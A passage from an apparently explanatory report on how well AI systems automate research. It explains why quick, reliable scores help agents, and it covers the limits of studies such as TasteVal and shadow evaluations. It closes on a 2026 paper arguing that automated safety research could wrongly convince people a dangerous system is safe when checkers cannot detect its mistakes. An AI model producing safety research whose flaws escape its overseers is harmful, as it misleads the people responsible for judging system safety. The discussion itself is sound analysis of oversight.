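### Why the results differ

AI systems did best when they could try an idea, get a reliable score soon afterwards and try again. They did worst when they had to judge an idea's worth before testing it, or decide whether a disappointing result came from a bad idea or a bad experiment. A quick, accurate test makes up for poor judgement because it lets the system reject bad ideas with little wasted effort. The survey of self-improving systems also found a link between reliable evaluators and progress.

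Other differences between the studies could explain some of this pattern. The agents in the shadow evaluations ran on an older model than the best one in TasteVal, and their projects lasted for days. Some of their mistakes, such as forgetting instructions and misjudging how much time was left, came from managing a long project badly. Newer models may manage long projects better, although the November results on TASTE do not show that judgement of proposals improves automatically with general ability.

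It is also unclear, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, how much of the work at leading AI companies requires open-ended judgement and how much consists of improving well-specified scores. If most of it consists of improving scores, AI systems could greatly speed up progress while remaining poor judges of research proposals. METR's estimate is consistent with this possibility, since it covers only well-specified tasks.

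People would still have to choose the scores, as they did in the studies of TasteVal and the ten safety failures. Choosing them is especially difficult in safety research, where the most important failures may be ones that nobody has learned to measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI agent is trying to deceive them. If the people checking this research can't detect its mistakes, producing more of it won't make the results they accept more reliable.
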